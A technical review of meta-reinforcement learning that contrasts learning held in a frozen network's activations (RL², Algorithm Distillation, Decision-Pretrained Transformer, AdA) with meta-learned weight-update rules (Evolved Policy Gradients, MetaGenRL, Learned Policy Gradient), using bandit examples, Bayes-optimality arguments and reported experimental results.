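# Learning algorithms implemented in activations versus meta-learned weight-update rules

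## What is learned, and where it is kept

In meta-reinforcement learning, long training over many tasks produces a reinforcement-learning algorithm, or part of one, that a researcher would otherwise write by hand. The product can take two forms, which differ in where the results of learning are stored. One is a neural network whose weights no longer change, but which still improves at a new task because its internal state holds a usable trace of what has happened so far. The other is a rule for changing weights, which trains a new agent much as a human-designed algorithm would and stores the results in that agent's weights.

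### Basic terms

In reinforcement learning an agent improves by trial and error. At each time step it receives an observation, picks an action and gets a numerical reward. Its *policy* is the function that turns what it has to go on into probabilities over actions. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, after which the environment resets. The *return* is the sum of rewards from some moment onwards, with later rewards usually shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

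G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86.

A *value function* gives the return an agent can expect from a given state if it follows a given policy. The agent could estimate it by playing episodes to the end and averaging the returns. *Bootstrapping* is quicker: the agent moves its prediction for the present state towards a target that contains its own prediction for the next one,

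V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where s′ is the next state and α a step size. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, works through a small case of the same idea with estimates for single moves: a corridor of three squares, a reward of 1 for leaving it at the far end, γ = 0.9 and every estimate at zero. After the first episode the estimate for stepping forward from the last square is 1. After the second, the middle square's estimate is 0.9, and after the third the first square's is 0.81. The later figures rest on a neighbour's estimate, with no new reward behind them. The price is that the target shifts whenever the estimates do, and with neural networks the process can diverge.

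*Policy gradient* methods directly adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that most steeply increases the average return. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) treats this as plain gradient ascent on the return. Many agents combine a policy gradient with a value function, which provides the standard for judging each action.

When the policy is a neural network, its *weights* are the strengths of its connections. They persist from one input to the next, and ordinary reinforcement learning changes only them. The *activations* are the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. Most are discarded at the next step, but a recurrent network feeds some of them back to itself, and this *hidden state* lets early inputs affect later outputs. Changing the weights usually requires a backward pass through the network, which uses memory and computation, whereas changing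 the activations requires only the forward pass that the agent already runs to act.

### The two-armed bandit

The difference is easy to see in a bandit problem, a small task with no changing state. The agent pulls one of several slot-machine arms, each of which gives a random reward, and tries to collect as much as possible over a fixed number of pulls. *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) used a version with two arms. The left arm gives a reward of 1 with probability p₁ and the right arm with probability p₂; otherwise the reward is 0. The two probabilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 and stay fixed for 100 pulls, and the agent never sees them.

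The measure of failure is *regret*, which is the better arm's payout probability minus the chosen arm's, summed over all pulls. An agent that ignores its rewards earns 50 on average over 100 pulls, whichever arms it favours. An agent that knew the better arm from the start would earn about 66.7, because the larger of two uniform draws averages two thirds. Ignoring the rewards therefore leads to an expected regret of about 16.7. A learning algorithm can reduce this but not eliminate it, since finding out about the worse arm means pulling it.

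In this task, an ideal learner has to remember only four whole numbers, the wins and losses on each arm, because they contain all the information in the history about p₁ and p₂. For example, after three wins and one loss on the left arm, a flat prior for that arm becomes a Beta(4, 2) distribution with mean 2/3. If the right arm is untried, its distribution still has a mean of 1/2 and a much wider spread. Whether the learner should next pull the promising left arm or the unknown right arm depends on these counts and on how many pulls remain.

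A policy gradient stores what the agent learns in the policy's weights. Suppose an agent with a single weight w chooses between two arms and pulls the left one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). At w = 0 the arms are equally likely. If the agent pulls left and wins a reward of 1, the simplest policy gradient with a step size of 1 raises w to 0.5 and the probability of pulling left to about 0.62. If it pulls left and loses, w doesn't change, because the update is multiplied by a reward of zero. The usual fix is to subtract an estimate of the expected reward first, so that w falls when pulling left turns out worse than expected. The choice of multiplier has a large effect on how fast the agent learns, and an outer loop can make that choice in place of a human designer.

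### Two loops and a lifetime

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) defines a reinforcement-learning algorithm as a function that maps data, in the form of episodes, to the parameters of a policy. Meta-reinforcement learning trains that function. The *inner loop* is the learning the function does within one task. The *outer loop* is the slow process that samples a task, runs the inner loop on it, and uses the rewards to adjust the function so that it would have done better. The numbers that the outer loop sets, and that stay frozen afterwards, are the *meta-parameters*.

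A *lifetime* is one run of the inner loop on one task, and it often spans many episodes. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) call it a trial in *RL²*, while Wang and colleagues use "episode" for a lifetime of 100 pulls on one pair of bandit arms. Lifetimes range from a few episodes in work on fast adaptation to thousands or more in work that aims for a general-purpose algorithm.

The tasks come from a *meta-training distribution*, which in the bandit is the rule that draws p₁ and p₂. The tasks can in principle be anything, but Beck and colleagues note that in practice they commonly share states and actions and differ in rewards, dynamics and starting conditions. The designer builds the tasks and chooses what form of algorithm the outer loop can learn, instead of writing the algorithm directly.

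The designer must also decide which rewards the outer loop counts. It can count every reward in the lifetime, so that exploration, from the first pull, must raise later rewards enough to make up for those it loses. It can also leave out some opening episodes, which favours riskier exploration because early failures don't lower the total. Wang and colleagues counted all 100 pulls. They trained on 20,000 lifetimes and then tested on 300 new ones with the learning rate at zero, so any improvement within a test lifetime had to happen without weight changes.

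Meta-training needs far more data than learning a single task, but it makes later learning faster. It also fits the resulting algorithm to the training tasks, which may make that algorithm less general than a hand-designed one.

### One description for both routes

Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning*, put the two routes into a common form. An agent that learns over its lifetime is a map from its previous state and latest experience to a new state and an action. With η for the meta-parameters,

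aₜ, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ, rₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁; η),

where h is the agent's state, o the observation, r the reward and a the action. The previous action has to be among the inputs, since a reward is useless to a learner that cannot tell which action earned it. And h has to survive the end of an episode, or the agent would begin each one as a novice.

The methods differ in what h is. In RL², the method of Duan and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues, h is the hidden vector of a recurrent network, and η is the network's weights. This single network computes f. Its frozen weights are the learning algorithm, and the changing hidden vector has the role that a trained policy has in other methods. For the bandit, Wang and colleagues gave the network 48 hidden units, in which it had to keep some equivalent of the four counts. A transformer fits the same form if h is the stored history. Each step appends the newest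 observation, action and reward to h, and the network recomputes its activations from that record. This is *in-context reinforcement learning*, which *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) defines as adaptation through the agent's context, with no gradient updates to its parameters.

With a learned update rule, h is the agent's weights, θ. The map f splits into a policy, which uses the current θ to choose an action from the observation, and a rule that periodically rewrites θ based on what happened. Only the rule contains meta-parameters. In Learned Policy Gradient, introduced in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), a trained network supplies the multiplier that a human-designed formula supplied in the one-weight bandit agent. Strictly, h also includes the agent's experience since the last update, because Oh and colleagues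 updated their agents every 20 time steps during meta-training.

| Stage | Learning in activations (RL²) | Learned update rule (Learned Policy Gradient) |
|---|---|---|
| Outer loop, across tasks | The network's weights change | The update rule's weights change |
| Start of a new lifetime | The hidden vector resets; the network's weights carry over | The agent gets fresh weights; the update rule carries over |
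| Within a lifetime, after meta-training | The hidden vector changes at every step; all weights stay frozen | The agent's weights change at intervals; the update rule stays frozen |

The agent's weights store different information in the two approaches. In RL², they hold what is common to all the tasks, while the activations hold what the agent has learned about the current task. With a learned update rule, the agent's weights hold what is particular to the current task, and a second network that never chooses an action holds what the tasks have in common. A statement such as "the agent learned without changing its weights" is therefore informative only if it is clear which network it refers to.

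### Neighbouring cases

Model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, also has an outer loop, an inner loop and weights that change within a task. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, used the outer loop to find good *starting* weights θ₀. On a new task i the agent collects some experience and takes an ordinary policy-gradient step,

θᵢ = θ₀ + α∇J(θ₀),

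where J is the expected return on that task. It then collects more experience with the new weights θᵢ, and the outer loop shifts θ₀ in the direction that would have made *that* return higher. To find the direction, the outer loop differentiates through the inner update, which Beck and colleagues call a meta-gradient. Training a learned update rule can involve the same kind of calculation, and this is probably why the two are easy to run together. But the outer loop in MAML decides only where learning begins. For the one-weight bandit agent it would choose the initial w, and a human formula would still fix how far w moves after a win. The line does blur at one point, since Finn and colleagues allow the outer loop to set the step size α as well, and a step size is part of an update rule, if a small part.

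Oh and colleagues instead group MAML with RL², arguing that neither clearly separates the agent from the algorithm. MAML's starting weights and RL²'s trained recurrent network each belong to one architecture and cannot train another. This grouping makes sense if the goal is an algorithm that other people can use. But MAML learns within a lifetime by updating its weights with a hand-designed rule, so it belongs with the weight-update methods in a classification by where learning happens.

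The same caution applies to recent work on language-model agents. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared keeping experience in the context with writing it into the weights, on 109 tasks such as repairing code and fixing database queries. Replaying past attempts in the context raised the average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%. Adding weight updates by GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores each attempt against the average of its group, raised it to 51.6%. The experiment shows that an agent can keep experience in both places at once, but it offers no evidence about update rules discovered by an outer loop, because researchers designed both of the weight-update methods it used.

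A fixed policy that only reacts to its observations can also be mistaken for one that learns. A robot that steers around furniture behaves differently in every room, though it may have learned nothing since it left the factory. Such a policy can be the best possible one for a single known task, but when the task is unknown, the best policy has to depend on the history, because the agent can identify the task only from that history. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, therefore look for *in-context improvement*, which is performance that rises as the context fills with information about the task.

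The bandit gives a clean test because it offers no informative observations to react to: every pull looks the same except for its place in the sequence. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from their network's inputs but kept the previous action and the pull number, performance fell to chance on all their bandit tasks, so the full network's success had depended on receiving its own rewards as input.

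An outer loop does not guarantee that the network it trains will learn in its activations. Kirsch and colleagues describe a meta-training distribution in which the first arm usually pays much better than the second. A recurrent network trained on it will come to favour the first arm immediately, whatever rewards it then receives. This is the right behaviour on that distribution, but it fails completely when the second arm pays better. The network has the same architecture as RL² and is trained the same way, yet it ends up with a fixed policy and does not use its capacity for memory. Experiments on a given network are therefore needed to establish whether it learns in its activations.

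### The comparison

Writing both routes in one formula lets us ask the same questions of each. Since f is a single unconstrained network in one case and a policy joined to an update rule in the other, the routes may differ in which learning algorithms they can express, and in which of those an outer loop can find. Another question is how well the resulting algorithm generalises to tasks unlike those in the meta-training distribution, where a bias like the one towards the first arm would hurt performance. It is also unclear how much a researcher can tell about what the agent has learned, and how, from examining a hidden vector, a set of agent weights or the outputs of an update rule. Finally, AI safety raises the question of whether either route produces a *mesa-optimiser*, a learned system that itself searches for outputs scoring well on an objective represented inside it. That objective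 need not match the one its designers trained for. Both routes produce something that improves an agent's rewards within a task, but whether it is a mesa-optimiser depends on how it computes those improvements.

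## Learning in activations: RL² and its transformer successors

RL² uses a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to train a standard recurrent network. The trained network can itself learn because of the choice of inputs, when its memory resets, and the period over which rewards count. Duan and colleagues, at Berkeley and OpenAI, and Wang and colleagues, at DeepMind, published the method separately in November 2016. Later work replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, and some of it also replaced the outer loop's reward objective with imitation.

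### How RL² works

At each time step, Duan and colleagues' network receives the current observation, its last action, the resulting reward, and a flag that equals 1 if the episode has just ended. Without the flag, the reset to the starting state would look like an effect of the last action. The recurrent layer uses these inputs to update the hidden state, and a final layer converts the hidden state into action probabilities, from which the agent samples its next action.

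The hidden state carries over between all the episodes of a task and resets only when a new task begins. After a large batch of lifetimes, the outer loop changes the network's weights to raise the average discounted reward of a whole lifetime. Duan and colleagues made these updates with TRPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can move the policy.

A policy gradient multiplies the update for each action by the return that followed it. In ordinary training that return stops at the end of the episode, but in RL² it continues to the end of the lifetime, so an action in the first episode gets credit for rewards in the fifth if it revealed something that helped the agent earn them.

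### Why this objective rewards exploration

Suppose that the left arm of a bandit pays out with a known probability of 0.6 and that the right arm is untried, with every payout probability equally likely. The right arm's expected payout is 1/2, so trying it once lowers the expected payout by 0.1. Half the time it wins, which raises the estimate for the right arm to 2/3. An agent that stays with the right arm after a win and otherwise returns to the left one then gains about 0.067 per pull after a win, or 0.033 per pull on average. Three further pulls therefore make up for the initial loss, and any more produce a net gain. If only one pull is left, trying the right arm is a mistake because the agent can't use what it learns.

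RL² learns to explore this way without a novelty bonus. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes the need to explore as implicit in the objective, since an agent that quickly identifies its task collects more reward in the remaining episodes. The objective also trains the agent to stop exploring when too little time remains to use new information, because that information would add nothing to the total reward.

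Wang and colleagues built a bandit with eleven arms and five pulls per lifetime that made this trade unusually stark. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1, and the position of the good arm changed from lifetime to lifetime. The eleventh arm paid a tenth of the good arm's number, so a reward of 0.2 meant that arm 2 was the good one. On the first pull, the eleventh arm pays 0.55 on average, against 1.4 for any other arm. Over five pulls, however, an agent that starts with the eleventh arm and then pulls the good arm earns 20.55 on average, while an agent that tries the ordinary arms one by one and stays with the good arm if it finds it earns 11. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and then switched to the good arm.

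### What the hidden state has to hold

In the two-armed bandit, the four counts of wins and losses determine what the agent should believe about each arm. Before any pull, every payout probability p for an arm is equally likely, and the estimate is 1/2. A win is twice as likely from an arm with p = 0.8 as from one with p = 0.4, so after a win the probability density is proportional to p. Scaled to add up to 1 it is 2p, and its mean is

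∫₀¹ p · 2p dp = 2/3.

If the next pull of the same arm loses, the estimate returns to 1/2. In general, the estimate is (wins + 1)/(pulls + 2), so the order of wins and losses doesn't matter.

This compresses the history. Each pull has four possible outcomes, since the agent can win or lose on either arm, so 100 pulls can produce 4¹⁰⁰ histories, a number with 61 digits, but only 176,851 sets of final counts. The counts are a *sufficient statistic*, so the agent should behave the same way from then on after any two histories with the same counts.

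The network can store any equivalent of the counts, as long as counts that require different actions produce different hidden states and the weights update the hidden state correctly after each new result.

### The original experiments

Duan and colleagues compared RL² with bandit algorithms designed by statisticians. UCB1 pulls the arm with the highest sum of its average reward and a bonus that shrinks as the agent pulls that arm more often. *Thompson sampling* draws one plausible payout probability for each arm, given the results so far, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. The *Gittins index* gives each arm a number that includes the value of learning more about it. This method is optimal for an endless bandit with discounted rewards, but in practice the index has to be approximated. The table gives average total rewards over 1,000 new bandits, with payout probabilities drawn uniformly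 between 0 and 1.

| Arms | Pulls | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² matches or slightly beats the designed algorithms when there are few pulls. It was trained for the exact number of pulls in the test, while those algorithms are mostly designed for low regret in the long run, which helps explain how it can beat them. In the bandit with the most pulls and arms, RL² closes only 88% of the gap between random play and the Gittins index.

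The shortfall could occur because the network's memory is too small for 50 arms or because training in the outer loop doesn't find the right weights. To distinguish between these causes, Duan and colleagues trained the same architecture to imitate the choices of the Gittins method, and it then performed as well as that method. The network could therefore represent a better algorithm than the one reinforcement learning had found.

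The pattern was the same on small decision problems with ten states, five actions, and random rewards and transition probabilities. Each episode lasted ten steps. After 10 episodes, RL² had collected a total reward of 156.2, against 150.2 for the best designed algorithm. After 100 episodes, the best designed algorithm, an optimistic form of Thompson sampling, was ahead with 1,973.9, against 1,913.7 for RL².

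The largest test used mazes that the agent saw as camera images. Each maze and its target position stayed fixed for two episodes, so an agent with a useful memory should search in the first and walk directly to the target in the second. On new 5 × 5 mazes, successful first episodes took 52.4 steps on average and successful second episodes took 39.1. In 91.7% of the mazes, the second episode was no longer than the first. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied a lot with the network's initial weights. Even the best agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again.

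Wang and colleagues focused on how the learned algorithm differs from the one that trained it. In one experiment, the payout probabilities of two arms changed slowly during some lifetimes and quickly during others, and the agent had no direct information about which kind it was in. They fitted the network's choices with a simple learning rule that moves an estimate by a fixed fraction of each prediction error. The best-fitting fraction was larger in the fast-changing lifetimes. The frozen network had an adjustable learning rate in its activations, and it had lower regret than the same simple rule with the best single fraction.

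Their *two-step task* comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to distinguish learning by repetition from learning that accounts for how actions lead to outcomes. The agent first chooses between two actions. Action A leads to state X with probability 0.75 and to state Y with probability 0.25, and action B reverses these probabilities. One of the two states then gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the other with probability 0.1. Which state is better varies between lifetimes, but each action's transition probabilities never change.

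A reward after an unusual transition distinguishes two kinds of learner. Suppose A usually leads to X, but the agent picks B, lands in X anyway, and gets a reward. A *model-free* learner, which only strengthens actions that rewards have followed, will tend to pick B again, while a *model-based* learner, which uses knowledge of the transitions, will switch to A. The trained network switched to A, although the outer loop that trained it was model-free.

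Wang and colleagues caution that this pattern has other interpretations. Since the transitions were the same in every lifetime, the weights could hold a fixed response such as "after a reward in X, choose A". That response requires remembering which state is good, but not working out the consequences of each choice. The experiment is good evidence that the inner algorithm can differ in kind from the outer one, but weaker evidence that the network plans. Whether it plans bears on whether it is an optimiser.

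### The Bayesian account

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why a network trained this way should end up behaving like a Bayesian statistician, even though nobody builds Bayes' rule into it. It starts with prediction. A coin has an unknown bias, drawn uniformly, and a recurrent network must predict each toss from the earlier ones. Among the training sequences that begin with heads, two thirds have heads on the second toss, because coins biased towards heads produce more of these sequences. The network never sees the bias, but to minimise its average loss it must output 2/3 after one head, which is the probability Bayes' rule gives.

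The general form of the best prediction is

P(next | history) = Σ_θ P(θ | history) · P(next | θ, history),

where θ stands for the task. This is the average of what each possible task predicts, weighted by how probable the task is given the history. The outer loop samples tasks and then histories, so the weighting is already present in the data. The network only has to fit it.

For an agent that acts, the corresponding ideal is the *Bayes-optimal* policy, which earns the highest expected reward over the lifetime, averaged over the distribution of tasks. In the bandit, the value of pulling arm a satisfies

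Q(a | counts) = Σᵣ P(r | a, counts) · [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(a′ | updated counts)],

with Q equal to zero once no pulls remain. The updated counts include the new result, and through them the formula gives information its price. The outer loop's objective is a sampled version of the same average, so a network that truly maximised it would be Bayes-optimal more or less by definition. The substantial claims are that training gets there in practice, and that the hidden state comes to work like a table of counts.

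For the coin, the ideal predictor is a small machine whose states are pairs of counts, one for heads and one for tails. The states form a triangular lattice because heads-tails and tails-heads lead to the same pair. Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 memory cells on sequences of ten tosses. When they projected its memory onto two dimensions, the result looked much like this lattice.

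Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, measured how closely meta-trained networks match optimal agents. They chose ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all with known optimal solutions, and trained ten networks on each with lifetimes of 20 steps. The trained networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the optimal agents. Compared at many points during training, the networks differed from each other early on and later converged on the optimal behaviour.

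To compare the internal workings of a trained network and the optimal agent, Mikulik and colleagues borrowed the idea of *simulation* from computer science. One machine simulates another if the second machine's states can be consistently translated into its own so that the outputs still agree. The researchers fed the network and the agent the same histories, and trained a separate small network to translate one's states into the other's. They then checked what the receiving agent would do from the translated state.

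Translating the network's hidden state into the optimal agent's counts worked well, and those counts led to nearly the right outputs. Translating counts into hidden states sometimes failed, probably because the network's memory contains more than the counts. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave the network in different hidden states, and the counts alone can't determine which one. The training objective doesn't reward the network for merging these states.

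The positive half of this result needs a qualification, because in the bandit tasks the states of *untrained* networks also translated fairly accurately into counts. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to map each history to a different hidden state, so the counts can be recovered from that state. Finding them there is therefore poor evidence that the network has learned to use them, and the argument has to rest on the agreement in outputs.

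The account also depends on training having succeeded, which Ortega and colleagues call a very strong assumption. The 50-armed bandit shows that this assumption can fail even when the network is capable enough. Mikulik and colleagues restrict their conclusion to cases where the network can implement the optimal policy and training converges to it. Their tasks were also short and simple enough to have known solutions. For a large agent in a complicated world, Bayes-optimality is best read as what training pushes the agent toward.

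Designers do not always want a Bayes-optimal agent. As *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out, such an agent maximizes only average return. It is indifferent to risk, and it acts in an unfamiliar situation as if it knew the odds. The paper describes changes to meta-training that make agents sensitive to risk and to unfamiliarity.

### Algorithm Distillation

The imitation test of Duan and colleagues suggested a different outer loop: take an algorithm that already works, record it learning, and train a network to predict what it does next. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, did this with transformers. They ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm from scratch on many separate tasks and saved each complete history, from the clumsy beginning to the competent end. A transformer then learned to predict every action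 from the history before it, by minimising

L(η) = −Σ log P_η(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ),

summed over all time steps and tasks. Here h is the record of past observations, actions and rewards, and η the transformer's weights. Reward appears in the context, but the outer loop doesn't maximise it.

The method needs a context that spans many episodes. Within a single episode the source algorithm's policy hardly changes, so a transformer that sees only one episode can predict the actions well by copying that policy. Over many episodes the policy improves, and to predict the later actions the transformer has to output a policy slightly better than the ones in its context. At test time it starts with an empty context, acts, appends the results, and repeats. If it has learned the pattern of improvement, its returns rise while its weights stay fixed.

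Laskin and colleagues used tasks in which the agent can't guess the goal from its observations. In Dark Room, the agent has 20 steps per episode to move on a 9 × 9 grid. It sees only its own coordinates and gets a reward when it stands on a hidden goal square. In a harder version, it must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which makes 81² = 6,561 possible tasks. They report that the distilled transformers learned new tasks in context and needed less data than the algorithms they had imitated.

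A control on a ten-armed bandit supports their explanation. A transformer trained in the same way, but only on expert behaviour, did poorly. Experts' behaviour doesn't improve over the course of the record, so the transformer could not learn from it how to improve. RL² also learned successfully on bandits like those in training, and replacing its recurrent network with a transformer generally did not help. In that test, at least, the training method mattered more than the architecture.

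The transformer can learn faster than the algorithm it imitates, probably because it picks up the rate of improvement in its training data, which a researcher can increase, for instance by leaving out parts of each history. Moeini and colleagues cite a consistent finding that the rate of improvement in the training trajectories directly affects how fast the agent improves at test time. They also describe a variant with no source learner, which adds random noise to a fixed policy's actions and gradually reduces the noise to produce an artificial history of improvement. "Distilling an algorithm" is therefore a slight overstatement, because the transformer needs examples of improvement, but they need not come from a real learning algorithm.

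### Decision-Pretrained Transformer

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, train a transformer to predict optimal actions instead of using learning histories. For each training task, they give the transformer a set of interactions, which may come from random play, and a state in which it must predict the optimal action. That action comes from the task's solution, which the researchers must know or compute beforehand.

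A model trained only to predict the best action can still explore, because its predictions are uncertain and the agent can sample its actions from them. For example, an agent playing a two-armed bandit with uniform priors may have pulled the left arm once and won, and never pulled the right. The left arm is better in two thirds of the training tasks with this history, so the trained model gives it a probability of 2/3. An agent that samples from this prediction pulls the right arm one time in three. As results accumulate, the predictions become more certain and exploration fades out. Lee and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, this procedure is equivalent to Thompson sampling.

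They tested the model on five-armed bandits with noisy rewards. When it had to choose an arm using only a fixed set of past data, it matched Thompson sampling and clearly beat the rule of picking the arm with the best average. That rule can fail when a rarely pulled arm gives a lucky result. When the model collected its own data, it explored about as well as the hand-designed algorithms. On bandits with a hidden linear relation between arms, it matched an algorithm designed for such structure, even when its training data came from an algorithm that did not use that structure.

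But the Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to explore differently from RL². Ortega and colleagues had already noted in 2019 that this kind of training produces a Thompson sampler, not a Bayes-optimal agent. A Thompson sampler ignores how many pulls remain. In the example above, it would still try the right arm one time in three on the last pull, when the information is no longer useful. It also never takes an action whose only value is information. In the eleven-armed bandit of Wang and colleagues, the arm that reveals the answer is never the highest-reward arm, so it would never appear as a training label, and an ideal Decision-Pretrained Transformer would never pull it. RL² learned to pull that arm because its outer loop counted the rewards that came afterwards.

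*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) puts such methods into one theoretical framework by separating the algorithm that produces the context from the expert whose actions the transformer learns to predict. This separation clarifies what each method requires for training. Algorithm Distillation needs recorded runs of a good learning algorithm, and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer needs a solution to every training task. RL² needs only rewards, but its training has to discover the learning algorithm.

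### AdA

AdA, DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, kept reinforcement learning as the outer loop and scaled up the rest of the system. According to Moeini and colleagues, its training tasks came from a procedural generator called XLand 2.0, and the outer loop favoured tasks slightly beyond the agent's current ability. This made training much more efficient, because tasks that the agent always or never solves provide little training signal.

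*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compares AdA with human players on 30 hand-written tasks that AdA had not seen in training. Both got several attempts at each task, and their median scores rose with more attempts. AdA's median score rose at least as fast as the human one, especially over the first few attempts. AdA improved with more attempts on over 80% of the tasks.

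This is the most impressive demonstration of the RL² idea among the systems discussed here, but it shows something narrower than "learns as fast as a person". The comparison covers only attempts within one task, and leaves out the vast amount of play the outer loop used to prepare AdA for tasks in this particular world. The human players also had a lifetime of experience from outside that world.

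### In-context reinforcement learning today

A 2025 survey by Moeini and colleagues sorts current methods by whether the outer loop uses supervised training on recorded data, as in Algorithm Distillation, or reinforcement learning in an environment, as in AdA. Supervised methods need suitable data, and a model trained on contexts full of expert play can do badly when its context contains its own early mistakes. Reinforcement learning needs no such data but becomes unstable with transformers and long histories. One remedy is to train the agent with several discount factors at once. Another is to rewrite the objective so that tasks with large rewards don't dominate those with small ones.

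Early RL² agents did well mainly on tasks similar to those in training. One hypothesis is that they only identified which training task the new one most resembled and acted accordingly. More recent networks cope better with unfamiliar tasks, so Moeini and colleagues think they implement more advanced learning algorithms, but say that nobody knows why they do.

A language-model agent that rereads its failed attempts at a programming task and then succeeds shows in-context improvement. The experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues produced a large effect of this kind but did not establish what the model computes. The model might reuse a successful step from an earlier attempt, avoid an error it can see in the record, or weigh actions by their past rewards. Moeini and colleagues define reinforcement learning broadly enough to include imitation, so calling the improvement "reinforcement learning"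 doesn't distinguish these cases.

The ability also has a different origin. In RL² a designer chooses the tasks and the lifetimes, whereas a language model learns first from text that nobody arranged into tasks and lifetimes. Ortega and colleagues give a theoretical reason why this arrangement may not be necessary. If a learner with limited memory reads one very long stream of data, its memory must eventually return to an earlier state. Each stretch between two returns then resembles a separate lifetime with its own hidden task, so training on the stream amounts to training on a distribution of tasks. The argument shows that the conditions for meta-learning can arise without design, but not that a given model meta-learns as a result. They regard the possibility as a safety problem because, without a designed task distribution, nobody has chosen what the system learns to learn.

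## Learned Policy Gradient: a meta-learned rule for changing weights

In Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), a recurrent network trained by the outer loop determines how an agent's weights change. Earlier researchers had meta-learned rules for improving a policy, but the most general of these rules needed a value function trained by a human-designed method. Oh and colleagues removed the value function. Their agent instead makes predictions with no assigned meaning, and the outer loop discovers what the agent should predict and how to use the predictions.

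### Learned loss functions before LPG

Most policy gradient algorithms are defined by a *loss function*, a formula whose gradient determines how the agent's weights change. *Evolved Policy Gradients* (Houthooft, Chen et al., 2018) replaced this formula with a neural network that takes in up to about a thousand steps of the agent's recent experience and outputs a loss. The agent then reduces this loss by gradient descent.

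The outer loop used *evolution strategies*. It made 64 randomly altered copies of the loss network, used them to train 256 agents from scratch, and moved the network's parameters towards the alterations whose agents finished with the highest returns. This method doesn't need to differentiate through the inner loop, but every evaluation requires a complete training run.

On simulated robots whose bodies or goals varied between tasks, agents learned faster with the evolved loss than with PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm. In one experiment, a four-legged robot always had to reach goals on its right during meta-training. When the goals moved to the left, an RL² agent still walked right, though more slowly, while new agents trained with the evolved loss learned to reach the goals. On a hopping robot, performance declined and eventually collapsed when agents trained for longer than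 the inner loop used in meta-training. Houthooft and colleagues prevented this by starting some of the inner loops in meta-training from partly trained policies.

*Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives* (Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2019) introduced MetaGenRL, which trains the learned loss with gradients instead of evolution. Each agent trains a *critic*, a network that estimates the return after taking a given action in a given state. The policy takes one gradient step on the learned loss, and the critic estimates how much better the new policy's actions are. The outer loop then differentiates this estimate with respect to the loss network's parameters, so the loss can improve long before any agent finishes training.

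After meta-training on a lunar lander and a running robot, MetaGenRL trained new agents to hop on one leg, a task absent from meta-training. These agents reached an average return of 2,363, compared with 1,894 for PPO, 8 for an evolved loss and 5 for RL². But after meta-training on the running and hopping robots, MetaGenRL averaged only 18 on the lunar lander, where PPO averaged 187.

MetaGenRL's loss network also received value estimates from the critic. Without these estimates, new agents made no meaningful progress. The outer loop had learned how to use a value function but still relied on a human-designed method to train one.

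### What the agent predicts and what the rule receives

For each state s, an LPG agent outputs a policy, π(a|s), and a prediction, y(s), which consists of 30 numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. In a new agent these numbers are arbitrary, and they have no direct effect on its actions.

The update rule is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network with gates that control what stays in its hidden state. The agent acts for 20 steps, and the rule then receives the following inputs for each step t:

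xₜ = [rₜ, dₜ, γ, π(aₜ|sₜ), y(sₜ), y(sₜ₊₁)].

Here r is the reward, d shows whether the episode has ended, γ is the discount factor, and π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability the agent gave to the action it took. The last two inputs are the agent's predictions at the current state and the next one. A small network compresses each prediction into one number, so the LSTM receives six numbers per step. It outputs a number π̂ₜ, which determines the change in the policy, and a vector ŷₜ, the target for the prediction y(sₜ).

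The LSTM processes the steps from last to first, because the merit of an action depends on what happens afterwards. The return satisfies Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁, so an LSTM running backwards can compute it by keeping a running total in its hidden state. Oh and colleagues also reset the hidden state at the boundary between episodes, so that rewards from one episode can't affect the updates for actions in the previous one. In preliminary tests, the reset improved generalisation by making it harder for the rule to exploit patterns specific to one environment.

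The hidden state of LPG's LSTM is only working memory for a single update, whereas the hidden state in RL² carries what the agent has learned about the task.

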